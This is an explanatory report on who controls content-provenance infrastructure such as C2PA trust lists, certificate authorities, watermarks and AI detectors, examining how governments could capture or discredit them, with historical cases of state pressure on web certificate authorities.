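# Who Controls Authenticity Infrastructure When States Contest Content Provenance

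## What counts as authenticity infrastructure, and what can it show?

Authenticity infrastructure is the set of standards, services and organisations that people use to judge where a photograph, video or recording came from and whether AI made or altered it. It includes cameras that sign their pictures, software that checks the signatures, hidden watermarks in AI-generated images, programs that estimate whether AI made something, lists of recognised news publishers, and fact-checkers. Companies, industry bodies, charities and governments each run some of these parts.

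*What is provenance and authenticity infrastructure?*, by the human rights group WITNESS, applies the term "authenticity infrastructure" to whatever lets people capture, track and verify the source and history of digital media. AI detectors, publisher registers and fact-checkers also count, because people consult them to settle the same doubts. The idea is older than today's image generators. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and colleagues at WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy photos and video about fifteen years ago, after many people had dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn’t Happen* (2019), which contains an early use of the term, already listed surveillance through the new tools among its dilemmas.

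Much of the newer technology follows a single standard, C2PA, named after the industry body that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The coalition's participants include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it released the first version of the standard in December 2021. The standard sets out how a camera or program can attach a signed history, publicly called Content Credentials, to a media file.

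### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of police officers striking a demonstrator. Her camera supports C2PA and signs the file. She sends it to a newspaper, where a photo editor crops and brightens it in software that also supports the standard, and the newspaper publishes the picture with its history attached. A reader then posts it on a social media platform, which compresses the image and drops the attached data. Within an hour, people are arguing over whether AI made it.

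What someone can learn about the picture depends on which copy they have. The photo editor can check the camera's signature and confirm that the file arrived unchanged. A visitor to the newspaper's website can see that someone cropped the picture, and with what software. People who see the copy on social media have less information. They can look for a watermark, which would be there only if a participating AI tool had produced or edited the image, or run an AI detector to get an estimate. They can also check whether the newspaper is on a list of recognised publishers, but that concerns the newspaper's standing and has little bearing on this picture. Or they can wait for a fact-checker, who might call the photographer, compare the street with map imagery and look for other pictures of the same moment. Only the fact-checker's work directly addresses whether the police hit anyone.

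### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The camera's signature relies on three techniques that long predate generative AI. The first, a hash function, takes a file of any size and computes a short string of fixed length from it. SHA-256, one of the three hash functions that C2PA permits in its technical specification, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Finding a second file to match a given hash would take about 2^256 guesses, far more than any computer could make. But a hash alone offers little protection, because someone who alters the photograph can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

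A digital signature prevents the swap. The camera holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message m, the camera computes s = Sign(private key, m). Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, m, s), which succeeds only if someone used the matching private key to sign exactly that message. A forger without the private key has no practical way to produce a valid s.

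A stranger still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate ties the key to a named company, product or website, and a certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate. That CA may hold a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a "root" CA. The checking software follows these signatures upwards until it reaches a root on its trust list, a published list of the CAs it should accept. Websites and signed PDFs use the same type of certificate (C2PA, 2025), although C2PA keeps its own trust list. Software can check every link in the chain by calculation, but people have to choose which roots go on the list.

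### What the camera signs

The signed record attached to the photograph, called its manifest, has three parts. The first is a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. In C2PA's example of a photograph, these include details of the camera and its GPS location, a thumbnail, and a hash of the image data. The assertions must include a record of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the hash that ties the manifest to the file. If an AI model generated the image, C2PA's implementation guidance calls for the "created" action to carry a code identifying it as media from a trained algorithm.

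The second part, the claim, lists the assertions with a hash of each one. The third part is the camera's signature on the claim. One of the assertions contains a hash of the photograph, so altering a pixel breaks the match with that hash. Altering the hash breaks the assertion's match with the claim, and altering the claim invalidates the signature.

When the photo editor crops the picture, her software writes a second manifest with a new hash and signature, and records the original as an "ingredient". It also checks the original's manifest and stores the result. A later reader usually has to rely on that stored result because the new file does not contain the original image. If she had cropped the picture in a program that does not support C2PA, the recorded history would have a gap. According to C2PA's explainer, whoever signed next would be implicitly vouching for the crop.

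The signer is usually a product. C2PA's *FAQs* say that certificate authorities issue signing certificates for cameras and programs that have passed an evaluation, and that the core standard leaves out the names of people and organisations to protect privacy. Extensions can add them. The first signature on the protest photograph would therefore identify the make of camera, but it would identify the photographer only if she chose to add her name.

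### How a validator reaches its result

A validator is software that checks a manifest and reports whether the signer is trusted. Given the protest photograph, it works through roughly these steps, in whatever order its developers prefer:

1. It finds the manifest and checks that its structure follows the rules.
2. It verifies the signature on the claim with the public key in the signer's certificate.
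3. It follows the certificate chain to see whether it ends at a root on the trust list.
4. It checks that the signature dates from the certificate's period of validity, using a time-stamp from an independent service if there is one.
5. It may check for revocation, meaning that the CA has cancelled the certificate before it expired.
6. It recomputes the hashes of the assertions and of the photograph and compares them with the recorded ones.

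The specification defines three grades of result. A manifest is Well-Formed if it follows the rules on structure and content. It is Valid if the signature also verifies, the dates fit and no revocation has turned up. It is Trusted if the certificate chain also leads to the trust list. A photograph with a flawless signature from a certificate authority that is missing from the list is therefore Valid but not Trusted. Software may not show the same three grades. Docs.rs' *ValidationState*, which documents a software library for C2PA, lists only Invalid, Valid and Trusted.

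In practice the checks are less reliable than the steps suggest. For *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed recent versions of the standard and several products that use it. Most of the team work at a university in Maryland, and one works at the US National Security Agency. They found that "unchanged" covers only part of the file, because the standard lets a signer exclude some sections from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the GPS location in such a section. The researchers changed the location, and a validator that C2PA had certified displayed the false one without a warning. They could also replace time-stamps without detection. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 but failed validation a year later, although nobody had altered the file.

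Their most telling example is that of Adam Horshack, a photographer who showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one certified validator still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA's FAQs describe faking Content Credentials as infeasible because it would require breaking current cryptographic standards, but Horshack got a genuine camera to sign the image without breaking any.

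Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. They assessed the rules and products as they stood in April 2026, and report that C2PA and Google had already adopted some of their suggestions. The underlying hashes and signature methods are sound.

### Watermarks and AI detectors

A watermark is a hidden signal in the picture itself. When a participating AI tool generates an image, it changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and a matching detector can find the pattern later, often even after compression has stripped out any manifest. Google's SynthID works this way. Detecting a watermark is less certain than checking a hash, which either matches or doesn't, because the detector has to pick out a faint signal that noise can obscure. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft,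 which co-founded C2PA, warns that skilled attackers can remove watermarks or add them to pictures where they don't belong. Watermarks and manifests work better together, since a watermark can carry a reference number that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest. The study examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints (looser hashes that survive small edits). Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those depended on an exact hash match.

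An AI detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the image. It looks for statistical traces of AI generation in the content and returns an estimate, so it can mistake real images for fakes and fakes for real images. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might be about 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research that puts the precision of off-the-shelf detectors below 70% on hard tests. When fakes are rare, even a 95% accurate detector can flag more real images than fakes. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 protest photographs are AI-made, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the real ones and 95% of the fakes. It will flag 19 fakes and 49 real photographs, so about seven in ten flagged pictures will be real. Young and colleagues also see a paradox in improving detectors, because the more people trust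 a detector, the more damage its remaining mistakes will do.

### What each result proves

For the protest photograph, the possible results come to this:

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest Trusted, hash matches | A key certified under a listed CA signed the file, and the protected parts are the same as when it did | Whether the scene is what it seems, and whether someone misused the key |
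| Manifest Valid but not Trusted, hash matches | The same, except that the signer's CA is not on the list | Whether the signer is who the certificate names |
| Hash does not match | The file differs from the signed one | Whether the change was deceptive or routine |
| No manifest | Nothing | Whether the file ever had one |
| AI watermark found | An AI tool probably made or edited the image | How much it changed, and whether someone planted the watermark |
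| No AI watermark found | Nothing | Whether AI made the image |
| Detector score | An estimate | Whether this picture is one of the errors |

Even the best of these results does not show that the picture is true, as C2PA's explainer states. The word "authenticity" can obscure this because C2PA uses it for facts that someone can verify cryptographically as free from tampering, while Golaszewski and colleagues use it in a sense closer to the everyday one, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A photographer could stage the beating with actors, or caption a picture of one city as another, and the signature would still verify. The signed statements can also be false from the start, for example if the owner of an ordinary personal computer tampers with the signing program.

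Someone could also point a signing camera at a screen that shows an AI-generated image. Some manufacturers are trying to prevent this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional, but only for still images. Apple took a different approach in September 2026 with Reference Image, an optional mode in which the camera sensor signs the raw data before any software handles it. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, calls it the most reliable method of capture so far, but he notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for pictures of screens.

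A manifest can be missing for many innocent reasons. The camera may be old, the photographer may have switched the feature off, or, as here, a platform may have removed the data. C2PA's explainer advises against assuming anything about a file based purely on whether it has credentials, although its answer to whether people should distrust media without them begins with "Maybe". Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that missing credentials can still lower trust. Young and colleagues expect that scepticism about unsigned media may grow as signed media become common.

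Accurate provenance information can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone takes a genuine photograph, for example of police violence, and uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image. A website that displays only a short "AI" label would then make the real photograph look fabricated.

### Capture, discrediting and weaponisation

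A government that wants to neutralise the photograph can target the systems used to authenticate it. Three terms cover the main ways to do this, and they apply to both elected and authoritarian governments.

Capture means gaining the power to decide what a system accepts or rejects. For example, a ministry might order phone makers to use a national trust list, then leave off the certificate authority (CA) that issued the certificate for the photographer's camera. The picture and its signature would be unchanged, but phones in that country would report an unrecognised signer.

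Discrediting a system means destroying public belief in it or its verdicts without controlling it. A government spokesman might get a faulty camera to sign an AI-generated picture, show the result on television and tell viewers that signatures are worthless. A genuine signed photograph would still pass every check, but fewer people would care that it did. Discrediting increases the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist.

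Weaponisation means using a working system to harm people. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) warned that demands to "prove it's true" could become a weapon against vulnerable people. Police could download the protest photograph from the newspaper's website and, provided the time and GPS location in its manifest were accurate, match them to street camera footage and arrest the photographer.

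## Who decides which signatures are trusted?

The protest photograph counts as Trusted only if the camera's certificate leads to a CA on C2PA's trust list. C2PA keeps the list, so the companies that run the coalition have the widest say over which signatures are trusted. Other organisations, including the CA, the camera maker and the validator's developer, can also change the result for a particular picture. Many of these organisations are in the United States, which probably gives the American government more leverage over the list than any other government. But every government has some power over the phones and apps sold in its territory.

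### C2PA's legal home and steering committee

C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a Washington-based non-profit that offers standards bodies a ready-made legal structure. Under the membership documents in the foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), C2PA is a "series", or semi-separate unit, of a limited liability company. Delaware law governs its charter, and members agree to take disputes to the state and federal courts there. The foundation owns C2PA's trademarks but mostly lets the project govern itself.

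A steering committee governs C2PA. The group's *Membership* page listed eleven steering members in November 2026. Eight are American companies: Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Truepic and TikTok Inc., the company behind an app that China's ByteDance created. The others are the BBC, Sony and the French advertising group Publicis. TikTok moved up from ordinary membership in July 2026, as C2PA (2026) announced. Arm and Intel were on the first committee, according to an earlier charter from the Joint Development Foundation, but now hold lower grades of membership.

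The committee tries to decide by consensus, and its chair judges whether it has succeeded. Without consensus, a decision needs the votes of at least 75% of the active voting members. If all eleven are active, nine must agree, so any three can block a proposal. The seven American companies could block any proposal but could not pass a contested one alone. The committee also admits new members and can expel existing ones by a 75% vote, not counting the member concerned.

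General members can vote in working groups but have no seat on the steering committee. They include Nikon, Samsung, the Associated Press, WITNESS and three Chinese companies: Huawei, the phone maker vivo and the CA TrustAsia. Several hundred contributors, including the German government's security printer, Bundesdruckerei, have even fewer rights. Governments can therefore take part in C2PA through companies they own, but no ministry or state agency sits on the steering committee. The committee member closest to a state body is the BBC, a public broadcaster.

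### How a product gets a certificate

C2PA created its Conformance Program mainly because publishing an open standard gave it no control over how people used it, according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, who helped design the program. C2PA launched the program in June 2025 to assess signing products, validators and CAs. The steering committee has authority over the program, and a Conformance Task Force administers it. At the launch, two of the task force's three co-chairs came from Arm and Google, according to *Raising the bar for trust*, a post by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials.

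A camera maker that wants a signing certificate signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies evidence such as diagrams and documentation. If the conformance program's staff approve the camera, C2PA adds it to a public list of conforming products and issues a conformance letter. The company takes the letter to a listed certificate authority (CA). One such CA, SSL.com, says in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* that it checks the company's identity and legal status before issuing the certificate. A company cannot use an ordinary website certificate instead. *C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) explains that C2PA certificates have carried a C2PA-specific marking since July 2025.

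The certificate also records an assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed. The program began with two levels, and Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one. Young and colleagues suggest that validators show when a signature comes from a less secure product, so that people don't rely on it too heavily. Validator makers would then also decide how to display this, and two Trusted photographs could look different on screen depending on which phones took them.

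Much of the vetting has relied on companies' own statements. C2PA started with "self-assertion", in which applicants state that they meet the requirements, because it had no way to check them and wanted to launch quickly. Perry and Scouten's slides from November 2025 listed independent checks and four assurance levels for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still depended largely on what companies reported, with no examination of a product's source code or how it worked. They also found that the program set no security requirements for validators.

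### The trust lists

C2PA has a separate route for CAs. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that runs a CA and meets C2PA's Certificate Policy, a public set of rules for issuing and managing certificates, can join the trust list. Previously, C2PA kept an unofficial interim list internally. Until the end of 2025, a company could buy a certificate from any CA and ask C2PA to add it to that list.

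C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026 and no longer adds or updates entries. Conforming products must now get their certificates from CAs on the official list, though older certificates work until they expire. Validators may consult both lists during the transition if they show which one a signature relies on. According to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's Verify website was still using the interim list after the freeze. A photograph whose certificate led only to the official list could therefore have appeared as unrecognised on Verify, even though C2PA had approved its signer.

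A second official list covers time-stamping authorities, the independent services that record when a signature existed. The camera or program sends the service a hash, and the service returns a signed time-stamp. C2PA decides which of these services validators should trust, so it influences which dates they accept as well as which signers.

Three CAs have announced that they are on the official list, and all three are American. SSL.com, based in Houston, Texas, announced its place in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025). DigiCert (2025), based in Utah, says it was among the first to join and also provides time-stamps. Tauth Labs of New York followed in January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Tauth Labs Certified to Combat AI Fakes with C2PA Credentials* (2026). CAs don't have to announce that they have joined, so the full list may include some from other countries.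 C2PA publishes it in an online tool called the Conformance Explorer.

C2PA's membership page lists other CAs that could join the trust list. One is TrustAsia, which generated its root keys for website certificates in Shanghai, according to its *Independent Assurance Report* (2024). Others are in Japan, Greece and Germany. Membership does not put a CA on the trust list, but C2PA's published description of the rules does not restrict the list to particular countries. If more foreign CAs join the list, a signer that one country's CA has refused could try another's.

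### Who could turn a trusted signature into an untrusted one

Seven decisions affect whether the protest photograph appears as Trusted. The table separates what is documented about each decision from what a government could plausibly order. The last column is all inference. No government is publicly known to have given C2PA or a listed CA any of these orders.

| Decision | Who decides, and where | Documented | Inferred: what a government could order |
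|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Steering committee, under a US legal entity | Delaware courts hear charter disputes. Members must obtain any export licences they need | A US court could order a change in practice. US sanctions could bar members from working with a named company |
| Approving a camera or program | Conformance Task Force, with co-chairs from Arm (UK) and Google (US) at launch | Approval requires a legal agreement, and C2PA can withdraw a listing | US sanctions could prevent C2PA from making or keeping the agreement |
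| Listing a CA | C2PA (US) | C2PA can remove a CA | US sanctions or a court order could force a removal |
| Issuing or revoking a certificate | The CA. The three that have announced their listing are in the US | The CA checks the applicant's legal identity | A US court order or sanctions could make the CA refuse a customer or revoke a certificate |
| Time-stamping a signature | A listed service, such as DigiCert (US) | C2PA chooses which services go on the list | An order to drop a customer would leave its new signatures without an independent date |
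| Enabling an individual camera | The manufacturer, such as Nikon or Sony (Japan) | Nikon supplies certificates through its cloud service. Sony sells a yearly licence | Japan could order a withdrawal. Any country could make disabling the feature a condition of sale |
| Choosing a list and displaying the result | Makers of validators, phones and platforms, in many countries | Conforming validators must consult C2PA's list | Any government could require a national list in apps sold there, or specify one in its purchasing contracts |

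Sanctions are probably the strongest American lever. A court order requires a case and a legal ground, and constitutional protection of speech would make an order against a news photograph hard to justify. Sanctions apply more broadly. Once the US Treasury blocks a company, American firms generally have to stop dealing with it, and C2PA needs no separate instruction. If the Treasury blocked a foreign camera maker, C2PA and the American CAs would probably have to stop serving it. As its existing certificates expired, its new photographs would become Valid but not Trusted in validators worldwide, including in countries that had not joined the sanctions. American sanctions law exempts informational materials such as photographs, but it is unclear whether the exemption would cover certifying a camera.

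Export controls look weaker because they restrict the transfer of particular technology and don't usually ban all dealings with a company. Huawei has been on the US government's main export blacklist since 2019, yet it is a general member of C2PA.

Other governments have less influence over the central list. Britain, France and Japan are each home to one steering member, and a single member cannot block a vote. These governments, like China's, have more influence over the software that checks signatures in their own countries. They could order it to use a national trust list, much as some governments have tried to add their own certificate authorities to web browsers. Such an order would not affect people elsewhere, but it would affect the people who live under the police force in the photograph.

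A purchasing contract can have a similar effect without a new law. Governments buy large numbers of cameras, phones and software licences, and could buy only products that accept a particular CA. Some already promote the standard. In January 2025, the US National Security Agency, with Australian and other partners, released *Content Credentials*, guidance that recommends the technology but does not set purchasing rules. C2PA acknowledges in *Due Diligence Actions*, an assessment of possible harms, that governments could use provenance data to enforce restrictive speech laws. One safeguard it lists is that the specifications are open and optional, but a government could make them compulsory.

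None of these decisions settles whether a newspaper counts as a real newspaper. The news-standards body IPTC runs a separate list of verified publishers.

### What happened when Nikon revoked its certificates

The best-documented use of the power to revoke is Nikon's response to its own mistake. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software for its Z6 III camera that added a signing service, aimed mainly at media organisations and others who need their pictures to be trustworthy. About a week later, Adam Horshack exposed a fault that let the camera sign images it had not captured.

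Nikon first confirmed "an issue", without giving details, and suspended its Authenticity Service in a notice that Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced on 5 September. About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered users; PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes part of the email. Nikon said that it had confirmed the fault on 4 September, that the fault was in the function that records provenance, and that it would stop issuing certificates. It would also revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

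This left photographers who had done nothing wrong unable to sign new pictures. They could not buy a certificate elsewhere because, according to Nikon's manual, they have to import it from the company's cloud service. Their earlier pictures were also in doubt, since a strict validator might reject an authentic photograph because its certificate had been cancelled. A lax validator would accept forgeries as well.

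Time-stamps could not fully solve this problem. If a picture had an independent time-stamp from before the revocation, a validator could confirm that the certificate was still valid at the time of signing. But Horshack's AI-generated image also predated the revocation, so a validator that relied on dates could not distinguish a forgery from an honest photograph from the same week.

Revocation also did less than Nikon's announcement implied. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that Horshack found other verification websites still accepting the false images. Golaszewski and colleagues found that one certified validator still accepted them months after the revocation. Although Nikon could stop its customers from signing, it could not make other companies' software apply the revocation.

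A government order to a manufacturer would therefore be much more effective against future pictures than against existing ones. Officials who wanted to stop photographers from signing pictures during a protest could press the manufacturer to switch off the service in the country, without any change to the central trust list. The manufacturer might tell customers only that there was a technical or legal problem. Nikon already warns that the service may be unavailable in some countries or regions. There is no evidence that a government was involved in that warning or in the 2025 revocation.

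Sony has similar power over its customers. It charges $24.99 a year for the licence its cameras need to sign pictures. A photographer who cannot renew the licence, perhaps because of payment restrictions, may lose the ability to sign pictures, though the camera would still take them.

### The April 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski and colleagues examined whether C2PA would work as intended even if everyone in this chain acted honestly. They tested it against five goals. C2PA itself claims the first two, which are that a conforming validator can detect tampering with a manifest and can detect changes to the protected parts of a file. The researchers added three more that they consider essential:

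- The signing device and the validator should agree on the time-stamp.
- Validators using the same version of the standard and the same trust lists should reach the same result.
- A validator should detect a change to any part of the file.

They concluded that C2PA met none of the five. C2PA never promised the last three, so those failures are design shortcomings more than broken promises. The first two failures are more serious, and the researchers' main argument for them concerns revocation. If a validator accepts a key after its owner has reported it as compromised, an attacker with that key can sign a false manifest. The hashes will match and the signature will verify, so the validator will find no tampering.

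C2PA made revocation checks optional partly to protect privacy. Its standard allows only a method in which the validator queries the CA about one certificate at a time, which can reveal what someone is looking at. The researchers would prefer the validator to download a list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less. The Content Authenticity Initiative argues that time-stamps make an online check unnecessary when someone views a picture. That works for a certificate that was sound when the camera used it and later expired, but not when the key was already compromised at signing or when, as with Nikon, the camera was already faulty.

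Validators don't detect a replaced time-stamp because nothing in the signed data refers to the original. Some validators also accepted conflicting time-stamps as valid. These flaws could matter a great deal for the protest photograph, because a reliable date might settle the argument if the police claim that the picture shows a different demonstration from the year before.

The unprotected parts of the file, such as the Pixel 10 Pro's GPS location, involve a harder trade-off. C2PA allows them so that the data can be removed later, for example by a photographer who may need to protect a source. The researchers suggest recording legitimate removals with additional signatures, which would keep the privacy benefit without leaving the data open to changes.

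Some signatures may not last as long as the records they are meant to support. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, but the image from Arizona's pilot stopped validating within about a year. C2PA has promised that content signed while an interim certificate was valid will always count as valid under the older rules. A validator can apply that promise only if it still recognises the certificate and has reliable evidence of the signing date.

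The researchers advise policymakers to treat C2PA as an emerging technology and to require improvements before building laws around it. They call for mandatory revocation checks, secure time-stamps, consistent validators, protection for the whole file, independent audits of certified products and clearer public statements about the system's limits.

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis. Its *News* page for the following three months covers TikTok's promotion and a new implementation guide, but not the findings. The suggestions C2PA did adopt went into version 2.3 of the standard in January 2026. Version 2.4, released the same month as the analysis, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

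Mandatory revocation checks would give governments more power over which signatures are trusted, a risk that the researchers' summary does not discuss. At present, if a government forces a CA to revoke an honest photographer's certificate, many validators may ignore the revocation. If every validator had to check, forgers would find it harder to use stolen keys, but the government's order would also take effect almost everywhere. Publishing a reason for each revocation and allowing appeals would help separate security decisions from political ones.

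### Why flaws help a government discredit the system

A government needs power over someone in the chain to capture the trust list, but it can discredit the list with just a convincing example, which it can take from published research. A spokesman could show Horshack's signed AI image on television, and most viewers would not know that the fault behind it was in one camera model's software, or whether it affected the photographer's camera.

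Inconsistent validators would make his job easier. Suppose the newspaper checks the photograph with one certified tool, which reports it as valid, and the police use another, which reports it as invalid. Both sides could publish genuine screenshots. The newspaper would have to explain certificate expiry and trust lists to its readers, while the police could just point to the word "invalid".

Golaszewski and colleagues criticise promotional material and public statements that overstate what C2PA can do. If people have heard that Content Credentials are practically impossible to fake, a single signed fake may persuade them that the whole system is a fraud. They would have less reason to lose trust if they had been told from the start that a signature shows only which product signed a file.

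A government hostile to the United States could also use the origin of the research to discredit Content Credentials. One author works at the NSA, which helped write official guidance in favour of the system. The hostile government could cite the research as proof that even American intelligence distrusts the system, or cite the guidance as proof that American intelligence controls it. Neither conclusion would follow, because one employee's research does not establish the agency's position, and a government can support a standard without controlling it.

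Keeping the flaws secret would not be safer. Horshack's public demonstration led Nikon to suspend its service within days, and Google changed the Pixel 10 Pro after hearing from the researchers. Without these disclosures, forgers could have kept exploiting the same flaws while newspapers and courts relied on the signatures.

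## What happened when governments put pressure on web certificate authorities?

Much of what a government could do to C2PA's trust list still has to be inferred, but websites have relied on the same kind of system, certificate authorities (CAs), for three decades. In that time, governments have run CAs, misused them, built their own after foreign ones cut them off, and passed laws on which ones browsers must accept. Browser makers refused to cooperate in several of these disputes, and their refusals worked best where the government had no influence over the software people used.

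### How a trusted CA makes interception possible

When someone opens their email in a browser, the mail server presents a certificate, and the browser checks that it traces back to a certificate authority (CA) in its root store, the web's version of a trust list. An interceptor on the network can present a different certificate for the same address. If a CA in the root store signed it, the browser sets up an encrypted connection with the interceptor, who decrypts the traffic, reads or changes it, and passes it to the real server over another encrypted connection. The user sees no warning. Many governments already have the network access they need for this through internet providers, so they only need a certificate that the browser accepts. Almost any CA in the root store can supply one, because it can normally vouch for any website. A CA can also delegate this power by signing an "intermediate"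 certificate, and Google warned in *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) that anyone who holds one can impersonate any website.

### DigiNotar and Iranian users, 2011

Hackers first explored the network of DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, on 6 June 2011 and issued their first false certificates on 10 July, according to BBC's *Iranians hit in email hack attack*. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and began revoking the certificates, but it missed one that covered Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections to Google for weeks, until the certificate's contents appeared online on 28 August. Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated the breach, estimated that the attack affected about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

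Investigators could locate the victims because browsers had checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. ITPro's *Iranians the target of DigiNotar hack?* reported that more than 99% of those queries came from Iran during the attack. C2PA keeps such checks optional because they leak private information, but in this case the leak also exposed the scale of the attack.

The evidence shows whom the attack targeted, but not who carried it out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of certificate issuer DigiNotar* lists the attacker as unknown. The case against the Iranian government rests on motive and access. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher quoted in CIO at the time, argued that Google had cut off Iran's surveillance of Gmail in 2010 by encrypting the service by default, and that Iran hacked foreign CAs because it had none of its own. An adviser at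 the security company Sophos said only that the government or internet providers "may" have used the certificates. Some state involvement seems likely, because redirecting so much traffic would have been difficult without access to Iranian networks.

Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company filed for bankruptcy. Its honest customers, including Dutch government agencies, had to find new certificates elsewhere.

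### France's ANSSI in 2013 and China's CNNIC in 2015

Two state-run CAs later made similar mistakes, and browser makers treated them differently.

On 3 December 2013, Google discovered unauthorised certificates for several of its domains, issued from an intermediate certificate under ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Google immediately blocked the intermediate certificate in Chrome and alerted other browser makers. ANSSI found that a commercial device had been using it to inspect encrypted traffic on a private network, with the users' knowledge, and acknowledged that this broke its procedures. The agency traced the device to the French Treasury, according to Benton Institute's *Google catches French finance ministry pretending to be Google*. The intercepted traffic was apparently only that of Treasury staff, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Browsers Block an Improperly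 Issued Certificate* reported no suggestion that anyone had broken the law. Google continued to trust ANSSI, but later limited it in Chrome to French domains such as those ending in .fr.

CNNIC, the China Internet Network Information Center, manages China's .cn domains. In March 2015, Google found false certificates for its sites that traced back to an intermediate certificate CNNIC had issued to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. According to Mozilla (2015), CNNIC had labelled the intermediate certificate as a test and made it valid for only 23 days, but had not limited which sites it could cover. MCS installed it in a firewall that inspected encrypted traffic. When someone on the company's network visited Google, the firewall automatically created a false certificate for the site. MCS had never written the statement of practices that a certificate authority is supposed to have.

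Google and CNNIC investigated together, and Google security engineer Langley (2015) wrote that neither believed anyone had used the certificates outside MCS's test network. Google nevertheless announced on 1 April that its products would stop recognising CNNIC, although Chrome would accept the CA's existing certificates for a limited time. Mozilla rejected certificates that CNNIC issued from 1 April onward. Two weeks later, Sophos (2015) checked new versions of Apple's and Microsoft's systems and found CNNIC still in their root stores.

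CNNIC denied direct involvement. China's foreign ministry told reporters that all parties should stop "accusing each other without proof", according to AFP's *China blasts Google security move as 'unacceptable'* (2015). GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, made a much stronger accusation than Google did. In *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks*, it called the incident "concrete proof" that CNNIC, and by extension China's internet regulator, had taken part in earlier attacks on Google and Yahoo users. The incident did not prove this, because Google's findings show only that a state-run CA gave a dangerous certificate to a careless customer, not that anyone in the Chinese government used it to intercept traffic.

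The difference in treatment is awkward for browser makers. They kept trusting ANSSI after a French government department intercepted traffic, but two browsers removed CNNIC after a foreign customer did so in a laboratory. The harsher treatment was defensible because CNNIC had given its full authority to an outside company without making sure that the company could protect it. But a Chinese official could reasonably have asked whether distrust of China also played a part. C2PA would face the same question if it removed one country's CA and only restricted another's.

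### Kazakhstan's national certificate, 2015 to 2020

In late 2015, Kazakhstan's main internet provider, Kazakhtelecom, announced that users would have to install a government certificate from January 2016. The government dropped the plan after a widespread backlash, according to the digital rights group EFF, but revived it in 2019. On 17 July, internet providers texted customers telling them to install a government root certificate on their devices. If people added the government's CA to their own root stores, providers could intercept their traffic without triggering a warning, so the government did not need to hack a CA or persuade a browser maker.

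The best evidence of what happened next comes from *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). Three days after the text messages, the researchers began connecting to servers in Kazakhstan from inside and outside the country. Each connection named a well-known website, and they recorded whether a false certificate came back. Of the 10,000 popular domains they tested, only 37 triggered interception. Twenty were Google services, seven belonged to Facebook, and the others included Twitter and the Russian social networks VK and OK. The government had presented the certificate as a security measure, but Raman and colleagues judged that this focus on social media and communication fitted surveillance better.

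The interception ran intermittently until 7 August. It affected 7% of the 6,736 servers researchers tested from North America, and 24% when they tested from inside Kazakhstan. Every affected connection passed through Kazakhtelecom's network, so Raman and colleagues concluded that the system was highly centralised. This is the clearest proven case of state interception on the list because the root certificate was the government's, providers told customers to install it, and researchers recorded the false certificates as they appeared.

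Apple, Google and Mozilla responded by blocking the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. They announced this on 21 August, two weeks after the interception stopped, so the block prevented a repeat but did not end the original attack. In December 2020, the government told residents of the capital to install a new certificate for what it called a cybersecurity exercise. Browser makers also blocked that certificate within about two weeks.

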